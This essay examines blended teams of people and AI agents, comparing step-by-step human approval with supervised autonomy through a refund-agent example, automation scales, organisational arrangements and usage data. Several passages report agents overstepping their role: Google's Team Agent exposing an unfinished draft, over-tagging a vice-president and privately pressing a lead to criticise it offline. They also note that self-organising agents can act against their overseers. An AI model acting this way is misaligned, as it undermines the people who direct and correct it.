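# Blended teams of people and AI agents, and the move from direct intervention to supervised autonomy

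## Blended teams, direct intervention and supervised autonomy

In a blended team, people and AI agents each do part of the same work. An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from text how to interpret a request, plan the steps to fulfil it and use tools for each step. A chatbot might draft a reply to a customer for a person to send, while an agent can also send the reply, look up the order, pay the customer and correct the stock list.

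Agents usually work inside a workflow, a repeatable sequence of steps that often spans several departments and software systems. People can share a workflow with an agent in two broad ways. In direct intervention, a person does, approves or corrects each step before it takes effect. In supervised autonomy, the agent acts on its own within set limits while people watch, handle exceptions and can stop it. Organisations that began with direct intervention are moving parts of their work to supervised autonomy, which changes what the people in the team do and which mistakes they can catch.

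Companies that sell or install agents use these terms loosely. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, writes of "blended teams" and advises clients to make clear when AI is only suggesting, when it is acting under review and when it is handling routine tasks alone. *Confronting the AI velocity gap*, an undated white paper from the IT services company Cognizant, uses "supervised autonomy" for the second of four stages, in which 20% to 60% of cases pass through without a person. It calls the third stage "governed autonomy" (60% to 90%) and the last "near-full autonomy". An organisation at any of these three stages could be practising supervised autonomy in the ordinary sense of the words, which requires that somebody watches the agent and can stop it. The percentage of cases that pass through without a person does not show whether anybody is doing so.

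### One refund workflow under three modes

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop because their $40 headphones arrived broken. An AI agent reads the message, finds the order and delivery record, checks the claim against the returns policy, decides how much to refund, sends the money and replies to the customer. The agent stays the same throughout this example, and only people's role changes.

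In the most cautious mode, the agent stops before the payment at an approval gate, where it must wait for a person's consent. A clerk decides each case from the agent's summary, the proposed amount and the customer's photograph, and she can open the full order if she needs it. A mistake by the agent takes a minute of her time when she catches it and costs $40 when she doesn't. Even when the agent makes no mistakes, the gate delays every customer, because the shop can issue refunds only as fast as she reviews them. She also develops approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, makes her still more likely to approve a mistake.

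The shop now lets the agent pay refunds itself. A manager turns on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking for consent each time, for refunds of up to $100 on recent orders. The agent escalates larger refunds and those on older orders. Escalation means handing a case from an agent to a person because a rule, a limit or the agent's own uncertainty calls for it. The agent decides ordinary refunds as requests come in. The manager sets the limit beforehand, and afterwards she reads totals, a sample of cases and whatever the system has flagged. She knows less than the clerk about any one refund but more about the overall pattern. A chart shows her a sudden rise in refunds on one product, which a clerk who takes cases one at a time could easily miss. Her span of supervision is the number of agents she can supervise this way without the work or the checking suffering.

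Errors cost more here because they repeat. The loss is roughly the number of wrong refunds per day, times the average refund, times the number of days until someone stops the agent. If the agent misapplies the policy and wrongly pays 20 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, a manager who checks daily limits the loss to about $800.

Without the daily check, the agent still decides each small refund under the same limit and writes the same log, but nobody reads it. The last human decision was to switch the agent on, and people learn of a fault by chance, through a complaint, a query from the bank or the month-end accounts. After 30 days, the same misreading has cost $24,000. This is no longer supervised autonomy, though an auditor who inspected only the software's settings could not tell the difference.

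Spending limits don't catch wrongful refusals, because the agent makes no payment when it turns away a customer whom the shop owes money. The shop may lose the customer, and it learns of the mistake only if she complains or if somebody checks a sample of refusals as well as payments.

Under any of these modes, the shop needs an accountable owner, the named person who answers for what an agent does. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, a review of research on mixed teams, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) write that an AI system, unlike a human colleague, cannot take full responsibility for a decision, so it is unclear how the team should divide that responsibility.

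### In the loop and on the loop

Practitioners usually describe these arrangements by where the person stands. With a human in the loop, work cannot pass a given point without a person's decision. The clerk at the approval gate has this role, so refunds stop if the clerk falls ill. With a human on the loop, work proceeds unless a person steps in. The manager with her chart has this role, and if she falls ill, refunds still go out, including those made in error.

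Cognizant applies both terms to the agents it uses in its internal processes, as its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, explained in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. "In the loop" means that a person must approve any transaction the agent initiates, on criteria such as legal review, regulation or ethics, and Cognizant has built that requirement into the agents. "On the loop" means that agents make more of the decisions themselves and the system brings people in for particular cases, such as a transaction outside the agent's scope. Hodjat said that Cognizant is adding more on-the-loop processes as its trust in the agents grows. Often a second agent flags the cases that need a person, who can then catch only problems in those cases unless they also sample others.

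The white paper from Cognizant makes nearly the same distinction under a slightly different name, "human-over-the-loop", and compares the two positions to a copilot who must confirm each change of course and an air traffic controller who intervenes only to prevent collisions or manage emergencies. Under its scheme, a case proceeds without review if the agent's confidence score is high and goes to an expert if the score is low. The obvious gap is that the expert never sees a refund that the agent gets wrong with a high score.

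The same document observes that people often use "human in the loop" loosely, and Cognizant's own executives do too. At Davos in January 2026, Surya Gummadi, the company's president for the Americas, said that agents may outnumber people but that the human still has to be in the loop, according to The Week's *Humans to remain important despite being outnumbered by AI agents Cognizant president* (2026). He cited trust, governance and the training of the agents, none of which requires a person to decide individual transactions.

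Others have complained about the phrase for some time. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) described it as unsettled who these humans are and where they fit. Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm, told TechTarget that the phrase is essentially meaningless because companies do not give the person the authority to say something is wrong. In the same article, the analyst Fern Halper asked whether the person is reasoning about the work or just reviewing outputs and clicking. These are advisers' opinions, not based on measurements, but the conceptual point does not depend on measurement, because an approval gate guarantees only that someone clicked, whatever that person knew at the time.

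### Levels, functions and roles

These ideas are much older than language models. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts concerned mainly with military systems, traces the term "supervisory control" to a 1934 study of how workers in a production team divided their tasks. In the term's later engineering sense, a human supervisor sets goals, monitors whether operations are normal, diagnoses trouble and intervenes.

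Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of vehicles that a person steers from a distance. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, as with the clerk's approval gate. At level 6 the computer gives the person time to stop the action before it happens, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. The refund manager is at level 6 if the shop delays its payments and at level 7 if it doesn't. At level 8 the computer reports only if somebody asks, which is similar to keeping a log that nobody reads. At level 10 it decides and acts on its own.

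A single number for a whole system's level of automation doesn't show which parts are more automated than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The paper argues that the choice matters because automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. The refund workflow divides into these functions as follows.

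| Function | Step in the refund workflow | A person approves every refund | The agent pays and a person watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Fetching the order, delivery record and photograph | Agent | Agent |
| Analysing information | Judging whether the policy covers the damage | Agent, with the clerk free to redo it | Agent |
| Selecting a decision | Settling whether to pay, and how much | Person | Agent up to $100, person above |
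| Carrying it out | Sending the money and the message | Agent, after consent | Agent |

Most of the workflow was already automatic when the clerk was approving every refund. The move to supervised autonomy mainly changes the table's row for decisions, and in that row only for small amounts. How autonomous the refund process is therefore depends on the function and the size of the claim. The table also shows a weakness in direct intervention. The clerk bases her decision on information that the agent fetched and interpreted, so if the agent retrieved the wrong order, her approval is no safeguard unless she checks the records herself.

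By the time of the National Academies report, researchers had begun to describe people and automated systems as teams. The committee adopted a definition of a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. It treated autonomy as relative, depending on whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had objected to the team metaphor. He argued that users who hear "teammate" may expect abilities the system lacks, and that terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances" make it clearer that people remain in control. The committee granted that the AI systems of the time fell well short of good teammates, but it defended the term. It argued that a soldier's helmet is not a team member because nothing in it depends on the soldier's next move, whereas a search dog or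 a drone can have a role that interlocks with those of the people around it. The committee added that calling such a group a team does not make its members equal in authority or responsibility.

That defence works for research on coordination, but it sets a stricter standard than businesses do when they use the phrase "blended team". The clerk and the agent depend on each other for every refund. If the agent pays refunds that nobody checks, very little interdependence is left, but a company may still call the arrangement a team.

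*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. It describes five roles that can be left to the user, and illustrates each with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the same model, tools and computer. As an operator, the user plans the research herself while the agent suggests search terms or completes her code. As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, leaves the reading to the agent, does the data analysis herself and can take back any task. As a consultant, she comments and redirects while the agent leads; she can pause it but may have no means of taking over. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, such as when it reaches a login screen or a consequential action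 that needs her approval. As an observer, she can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues count an agent that must consult its user before each action as one of low autonomy, so the clerk who approves every refund is not an "approver" in their scheme. The manager is an approver for the escalated cases. For the small refunds she is close to an observer, but unlike an observer, she can change the limits while the agent keeps running.

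Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can stop for consent at every step, and a less capable one can run unattended on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A refund agent that can issue only $5 vouchers but never asks for approval has little agency and much autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) ties higher levels of autonomy to progress in general capability. Feng and colleagues seem right that a shop can choose how much autonomy to give an agent. Their proposed test fits their main claim less well, since it sets an agent's level by the least human help it needs to pass a set of tasks, and that surely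 depends on how capable the agent is.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internally built agents by risk, adopts the five roles and places them in the line of research from Sheridan and Verplank through Parasuraman and colleagues.

### How many organisations use agents

The most widely quoted adoption figures come from the survey in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August 2026. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was at least scaling AI agents, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations was 22%. A *Financial Times* column carried by The Irish Times still treated the McKinsey figures as current and described growth among smaller organisations as flat.

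McKinsey's survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's trade-press article *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Use is lower within individual departments, with 12% of all respondents reporting that their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. An organisation can therefore count among the 40% while most of its workflows contain no agent. Respondents described their own employers, and McKinsey did not inspect the systems. The results also don't distinguish companies where clerks approve every refund from those where nobody checks. The nearest figure on that difference comes from a 2026 Deloitte survey quoted by TechTarget, in which 21% of respondents said they had a mature model for governing agents. The same survey found that 74% of companies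 plan to deploy agents within two years.

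## How organisations arrange people and agents

The refund shop had one agent and one person beside it. A company with dozens of agents must also decide who each agent works for. Most of the arrangements companies describe fall into four types: one person directs several agents, a team shares one agent, agents run a workflow and pass exceptions to people, or a central group runs agents for many departments. A large firm may use all four at once, sometimes with the same software.

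| Arrangement | Who assigns work | Who reviews it | Who can stop it | How work changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, several agents | That person | That person | That person | Each agent returns its result to her |
| One agent, one team | Any member | Whoever asked, or whoever reads the thread | An administrator who controls its access | Through a shared thread that any member can continue |
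| Agents run a workflow | Nobody; cases arrive | Specialists, for escalated cases only | The manager of the workflow | The agent sends a person the case and a summary |
| Central group | The department | The department checks the output, the centre checks the agent | Either of them | The centre delivers a tested agent or set of instructions |

### One person directing several agents

A programmer might ask one agent to fix a bug, another to write tests and a third to handle the documentation. She writes every assignment, reads the results and can end any session without asking anyone. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, increasingly work this way. The company's product announcement *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes them as spending much more of their time "delegating tasks to many Claudes in parallel".

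The journalist Evan Ratliff's company, HurumoAI, is an extreme case. Ratliff is the only human there, and the rest of the staff are AI agents, according to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*. They include two cofounders with human-sounding names and their own email addresses. The company's only product is an app that is supposed to automate procrastination, so the company is partly a joke and is weak evidence about ordinary businesses.

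The arrangement fails when somebody else needs the work. The instructions, false starts and reasons for accepting a result are all in one person's sessions, so a colleague who takes over receives the product without its history. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, similarly argues that if 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI, the company has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. Executives also tell him that teams of two or three people now quickly finish projects that used to take dozens, and that these teams clash with the legal, marketing and sales departments as they do so. The productivity claims are executives' impressions, not measurements, but the friction is plausible because the departments that must clear the work may be no faster than before, and the person who has to read everything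 her agents produce is no faster either.

### One agent shared by a team

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, puts a single Claude into each chosen channel of Slack, a workplace chat service. Anyone in the channel can assign it a task by tagging it. Claude posts a checklist in the thread as it works, and a second person can take up the task where the first left off, which removes much of the difficulty of handing over work done in private sessions. An administrator decides which tools and data Claude can reach from each channel, caps its spending and can read a log of what it did and who asked for it. According to Anthropic's product documentation, anyone in the company's Slack workspace can assign work by default, though an account owner can restrict this. An optional "ambient" setting lets Claude raise issues without being asked and follow up on tasks that have had no recent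 activity.

Anthropic says an internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code. This is a vendor's figure about its own product, and it doesn't show how much of the code people later rewrote. An administrator can cut off the agent's access, but each team has to decide whether a member may cancel a task that a colleague assigned.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, gives a much fuller account of such an agent in daily use. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used "Team Agent" over five months, and the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. The agent had its own account, teams could give it the same access as a colleague, and it could act without being asked. It filed bugs, scheduled meetings, summarised threads and sent people private messages.

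One user compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Its users were unsure of its place in the team, and the agent handled rank no better, tagging a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs. It also treated every file in a shared folder as current, so developers arrived one morning to find comments about contradictions between files that were just successive versions of the same document. When somebody asked in chat how a poster was coming along, the agent posted a link to the draft before its owner wanted anyone to see it. The agent had the necessary access in all these cases, but it lacked the team's unwritten rules about who handles what and when a draft is ready, which no access setting contains.

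Review also failed in a way specific to shared agents. When Team Agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was handling it and kept quiet, so the person who had asked got no help. A team could stop the agent by removing it from the chat or withdrawing its access to documents, and a #NoAgent tag kept it away from a particular message or file. Undoing its work was harder, because the document software offered no easy way to isolate and reverse one agent's edits.

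The agent's initiative also produced its best results. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. It also found a bug by a route that, in one user's opinion, no human would have tried. Qadri and colleagues chose their interviewees to include admirers and critics and did not measure the teams' output, so the study cannot establish whether useful interventions outnumbered harmful ones. Some of the paper's authors had built the agent, although separate researchers carried out the interviews and analysis.

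### Agents running a workflow while people take the exceptions

In arrangements like the refund manager's, nobody assigns the work, because cases arrive from customers, suppliers or patients. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented finance department agent called Heath Ledger. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts a short memo noting any discrepancy. It can ask for missing documents or schedule an invoice for the next payment run on its own, but a manager must sign before the firm releases any money. Heath Ledger therefore works under supervised autonomy when routing invoices and behind an approval gate for payments.

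Cognizant uses this arrangement in its on-the-loop processes. Krass also mentions Synthpop, which automates patient intake for hospitals and aims to eventually automate all the tasks of healthcare administrators. Rana el Kaliouby, one of Synthpop's investors, expects that people will still need to oversee the AI, but in a different way.

The success of an escalation depends largely on what the agent gives the person. In *AI & Humans*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) advise companies to let customer-service agents gather the facts and suggest common solutions, and to send people the unusual cases and any request for an accommodation. They recommend that the agent include a short brief with the case history and possible resolutions. The brief saves time, but the agent that writes it may have misread the case, as with the summary that the refund clerk reads.

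This arrangement can also leave people with a poor job. Herrmann's (2026) chapter, *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws on case studies of AI in machine maintenance and on older research on work design, which held that a good task includes preparation, planning, execution and control. He warns against leaving people only marginal tasks, which is a risk when they handle only exceptions. Exception handling can also make the work itself harder, because a specialist who sees only disputed invoices has few ordinary ones to compare them with.

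She may also have to answer for decisions she never made. *From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 study of what workers need from AI systems in different roles, uses the term accountability-authority asymmetry for cases where authority over an outcome has moved partly or fully to the AI system while the worker remains accountable for it. In the refund shop, the clerk would take the angry call about a refusal that the agent issued overnight.

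### A central group running agents for many departments

In one arrangement, a specialist group builds, tests and maintains the agents, and departments use them. For example, Wiles and colleagues cite the American bank BNY's account of "digital employees" on its payments team. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (2025) that BNY had dozens of them, each with a company login and a human manager. The bank's AI hub had spent three months building two types, one to repair vulnerabilities in code and one to validate payment instructions, and it assigned each copy to a team. By that account, a manager in the department supervises the agent day to day, while the AI hub makes changes to it.

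Some central groups distribute instructions instead of agents. Mollick describes companies that have their teams write down how work should be done as "skills", sets of instructions that an AI opens when a task needs them. One large company he knows has thousands of untested skills in its repository, and the useful ones are hard to find. He cites research in which AI systems struggled to pick the right skill when useless ones surrounded it. At another company, an AI council that meets a few times a quarter has to approve each skill, so a department may wait weeks for a small change. Mollick argues that the employees who do the work know which skills are worth writing, that a central lab must test and prune them, and that leaders must decide what the library is for.

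A shared agent also spreads its mistakes. If 20 branches of the refund shop used the same centrally run agent and it misread the policy in all of them, the daily loss would rise from $800 to $16,000. Each branch manager would see only $800 of it. The central group could see the whole pattern and stop the agent everywhere at once, but only if someone there read the combined figures.

### Colleague or tool

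Names such as "digital employee" raise the question of whether an organisation should treat an agent as a member of staff. Companies that sell agents have encouraged the idea. Microsoft's annual report on work, *The Year the Frontier Firm Is Born* (2025), predicted that every employee would become an "agent boss", someone who builds, delegates to and manages agents. The term presents workers as managers and agents as their subordinates, and it suits Microsoft's commercial interest in each worker having several agents.

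Users of Team Agent disagreed about how to regard the agent. One refused to call it a "teammate" because teammates are human. Another's team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". When an engineering lead told the agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking for such criticism to be given offline, and a colleague who saw the message concluded that the agent had feelings. Others found this kind of behaviour intrusive, and some moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent.

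Qadri and colleagues reject both "tool" and "teammate" as labels. A person starts an ordinary tool's actions and sets its limits, whereas Team Agent started things itself and sometimes told people how to behave. "Teammate" is also misleading, because organisations hold people to account partly through reputation and shame, and an agent has no reputation at stake and no capacity for shame. They would put agents in a new category of non-human organisational actors, with separate permissions and a clear line of responsibility to a person. This seems the most useful position in the dispute, because it replaces an argument about what the agent is with a list of decisions a company has to make.

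Mollick's objection is more practical. After using Claude Tag on his own team, he wrote that a helpful assistant is not really an organisational role, and that it was unclear to both the team and Claude whether Claude was everybody's assistant, a peer or a coordinator. It took orders from everyone and generated a lot of material. He would still keep an AI teammate if the team agreed on its role, for example as a devil's advocate. He thinks it should belong to the whole team, because if it belonged to one member, the others would wonder on whose behalf it was acting.

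He also treats the AI teammate as only one of four options. He and Lilach Mollick derive these by asking whether the AI takes a role of its own or is shared infrastructure through which people work, and whether the company keeps roughly its present structure or changes it deeply.

| | The company keeps its structure | The company changes its structure |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes a role of its own | AI as a teammate | "Dark and twilight factories" |
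| AI is shared infrastructure | Shared skills | An "organizational operating system" |

Claude Tag and BNY's digital employees both belong in the top left box. A company that dislikes the idea of artificial colleagues can choose another box, such as the skills library in the bottom left, which doesn't need a name or a place on the organisation chart.

### What the word "employee" does to checking

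Wiles and colleagues, from Boston University and the research institute of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), tested whether the label changes people's behaviour. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their employer lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

About a week later, managers who returned for the experiment received five documents with deliberate errors. Those in human resources received job descriptions, and those in finance received budgets. They had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used. They told another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's chart, and a third that it was Alex, a human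 employee. Within each field, every group received the same documents. The final sample was 813 managers.

Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome, but differences did appear among managers whose organisations already had agents on a chart. The table gives the average for those who read "AI tool" and the estimate for those who read "AI employee".

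| Managers with AI agents on their organisation's chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the errors caught | 37% | about 30% |
| Overall accuracy of the review (0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review when asking could cost them | 50% | about 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

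The paper reports a 16% decline in F1, an accuracy score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors. Managers in the same subgroup who thought a human employee had written the drafts showed no such decline, so the word "employee" alone does not explain it.

The "AI employee" label made managers check less well and request further review more often, but it also improved their decisions about when to ask. The experiment paid managers for asking when they had caught less than half of the errors, and penalised them for asking when they had done better. Most of them had caught less than half, and the label improved their choices by about 17 percentage points on the paper's measure of whether the decision to ask suited the quality of the review. In a real company, somebody would have to provide the further review, which would reduce the saving from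 the agent.

The subgroup result is a good reason for caution about the label, but it is too weak to support a general rule. If 23% of the final sample worked in organisations with agents on their charts, as in the survey, only about 60 such managers saw each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not randomise where managers worked, and the organisations with agents on their charts were larger and keener on AI. The paper reports that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI do not reproduce the pattern. On felt responsibility, however, the contrast between managers with and without such charts is significant only at the 10% level.

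Public accounts have been less careful. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a Harvard Business Review article, reports an 18% drop in errors identified and the shifts in responsibility as findings from more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the restriction to the subgroup. Fortune (2026) went further and wrote that the practice makes human employees worse at their jobs. Krass keeps the restriction. He also repeats a story from a manager whose organisation had named its agent Kevin. When there were errors, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Wiles and colleagues recommend that a company give each agent an accountable human owner and set minimum standards for review.

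All the managers checked drafts before anyone used them, which is direct intervention. It would have been a different test if an agent had already sent the budget.

### Who organises the agents

A company must divide work among its agents. Schneier and Sanders argue that old management lessons apply: delegate clearly, let workers try again, share information and measure the results. Their main evidence is Anthropic's account of its Claude Research feature, in which a lead agent splits a question among several sub-agents that search at the same time. Anthropic found that the lead agent had to give each sub-agent a clear objective, an output format, guidance on tools and limits, which matches common advice on delegating to people. Working in parallel improved research speed by 90%. The sub-agents also did better when they wrote their results to a common file system instead of passing everything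 through the lead agent. Anthropic found that splitting work among agents suits tasks with few dependencies.

One of the figures Schneier and Sanders cite supports the analogy less well. Anthropic's account attributes 80% of the differences in performance between agent systems to the total computing power they used. Schneier and Sanders read this as a case for delegation, since many agents can use more computing power than one. It could equally mean that spending more money on computing helps, however the agents are organised.

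In October 2026, in another post on One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that he had been wrong to think people would need to organise groups of agents carefully, as if building a company, and that this would take time to work out. He changed his mind after OpenAI announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI set the goals, divided thousands of agents into a few groups and changed their direction once. Within the groups, the agents shared ideas by themselves, exchanging about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. In Mollick's own smaller trials, OpenAI's coding agent started three agents to help when he asked for ideas for his next post, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

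Mollick's explanation is that much of management exists because people have their own goals, guard information and need time and effort to communicate, and that agents have far fewer of these problems. He adds that he does not know how self-organising agents would handle the long, unglamorous work that takes up most of an organisation's time. He also notes that agents which cooperate well with one another can still act against the wishes of the people in charge. The example is also open to doubt because mathematicians can check a proof however chaotically it was produced, while few departments produce anything that can be tested so definitely.

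Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, proposes to judge a group of agents by what passes between its members. His central idea is contextual transaction cost, the cost of keeping information usable as it moves from one agent to the next. Each handover takes time, may lose detail in a summary, may shift the meaning and may require somebody to check it. A group of agents is worth having only when the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and checking exceed those costs, plus the costs of computing and the added risk. Liu scores this as

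collective efficiency = (quality × probability of success) ÷ (1 + λ × cost),

where λ sets how heavily cost counts.

He then simulated 8,000 office tasks and tested each under seven forms of organisation. Three forms that copy human institutions did worse than a single agent: a step-by-step pipeline by 4.3 points of efficiency, a manager with subordinates by 7.9 and a debating committee by 12.7. Agents that shared a common store of evidence beat the single agent by 7.6 points, and a system that changed its structure to suit the task beat it by 11.4. Liu attributes the committee's result to its members often making the same errors, so their debate only appears to bring together independent opinions.

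These numbers illustrate the theory but do not confirm it, because they come from a simulation in which Liu decided what makes handovers expensive, and the score falls as cost rises. Liu also ran 80 trials with real models on software repair, long documents, legal review and research summaries. With commercial models, the shared store produced slightly better work than the single agent (94 against 92 for quality) but was far less efficient (45 against 81) because the handovers cost so much. A single agent was the better arrangement for small tasks that a strong model could handle.

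Liu's approach to information sharing is closer to Schneier and Sanders's than their titles suggest, since Anthropic's common file system is nearly the same as Liu's shared store. They disagree about whether a human organisation chart is a good model for a group of agents, and so far neither side has shown much about ordinary companies. The more durable part of Liu's paper is a short list of questions for a vendor who offers an "AI team": what evidence the agents pass to each other, where information gets lost, how the system detects errors and which person remains accountable. These questions apply just as well if the agents have organised themselves.

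### Whether mixed teams do better

The best-known summary of earlier experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. They did worse in tasks that required a decision and relatively better in tasks that required them to create something. The combination outperformed the better of the two when the person was initially better than the AI, and underperformed when the AI was better. Nearly all of these systems gave advice or predictions, so the findings are mainly of historical interest for work with agents.

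Averages of this kind hide large differences between people. Schneier and Sanders cite Harvard research on medical imaging in which AI assistance improved some doctors' diagnoses and worsened others'. In the refund shop, the agent's summary might help one clerk and hinder another.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Participants worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without a generative AI assistant. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. A person with the assistant thus did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a second person to work with the assistant improved the average result very little. The AI only responded to prompts and had no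 share of the work to complete unasked, so the word "teammate" in the title overstates its role.

An experiment in the first version of Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to a blended team. It randomly paired 2,310 participants with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank. The agent could send messages, edit the text and generate images in the same workspace as its partner. Output per worker was 60% higher in the mixed pairs, but this measure favours them because their output is divided by one worker rather than two. Mixed pairs wrote better text, while pairs of people produced better images. In a field test with about five million impressions, advertisements from the two kinds of pair performed about equally well overall. The agent worked only inside a workspace where mistakes had minor consequences and a person was present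 throughout.

Much of the other research labelled human-AI teaming also concerns assistants. Qadri and colleagues cite Hughes and Habli's review of 53 experiments, nearly half of which paired one person with a system that waited for instructions. Team Agent had far more freedom, but the Google study had no comparison group and did not measure performance.

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that followed teams for weeks as they worked with an agent that chose when to speak. Over five weekly sessions, 17 teams of undergraduates solved problems in a chat with an agent called Alex Ivy. One version of the agent challenged quick agreement, while a supportive version drew in quieter members. Students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session that the researchers analysed. Yet when students rated how well members built on one another's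 ideas, teams with the supportive version began below the others and ended above them. A single-session trial, the usual design, would have recorded only the poor start. The paper also cites Berger and colleagues (2026), who argue that experiments underestimate the benefits of working with AI when people can't learn from repetition.

That objection might justify a milder verdict on the older experiments, but *Out of sync* cannot settle the question. Every team in it had an agent, the sessions involved only about ten minutes of chat, and the improvement was in students' opinions of their collaboration, not in the quality of their answers. Alex Ivy could also only talk. None of these experiments compared the results of teams with and without an agent that could pay a customer or change a company's records without supervision.

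## What usage data show about the move away from step-by-step approval

Measuring how much freedom people give agents in their own work requires usage records, because experiments only show how people behave in tasks that researchers set. The companies that sell the agents hold most of these records. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. The logs show how often users later remove this requirement.

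### What Anthropic measured

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 in Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. Thousands of other companies use the API to build Claude into their own products, so its data cover many more kinds of agent, but there the researchers could examine only individual tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message). Privacy constraints kept them from reading the transcripts, so they had Claude classify the material and checked its work against internal data where they could.

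Claude Code's independence was measured by turn length, the time from when Claude starts working to when it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted by the user. "Full auto-approve" means Claude ran without any manual approval.

| Measure in Claude Code | Lower or earlier figure | Higher or later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | roughly 20%, users with fewer than 50 sessions | over 40%, users with 750 sessions |
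| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, users with around 10 sessions | around 9%, more experienced users |
| Median length of a turn | 40 seconds | 55 seconds, with no clear trend and a typical value of 45 |
| 99.9th-percentile turn, which one turn in a thousand exceeds | under 25 minutes, late September 2025 | over 45 minutes, early January 2026 |

Half of all turns end in under a minute, and the growth in turn length is among the rare long ones. This growth continued smoothly across new model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that experienced users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to the number of users doubling within weeks and to people returning from their holidays to more tightly defined tasks. Turn length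 thus depends on who is using the product and for what, as well as on how much freedom they allow it.

Anthropic also concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this with the longest turns, which by then lasted about 42 minutes. But the five hours are how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes are how long Claude worked, so an agent that did five hours of human work in 40 minutes would show no overhang. Anthropic grants that the two figures are not directly comparable, and the comparison is therefore weak evidence of an overhang.

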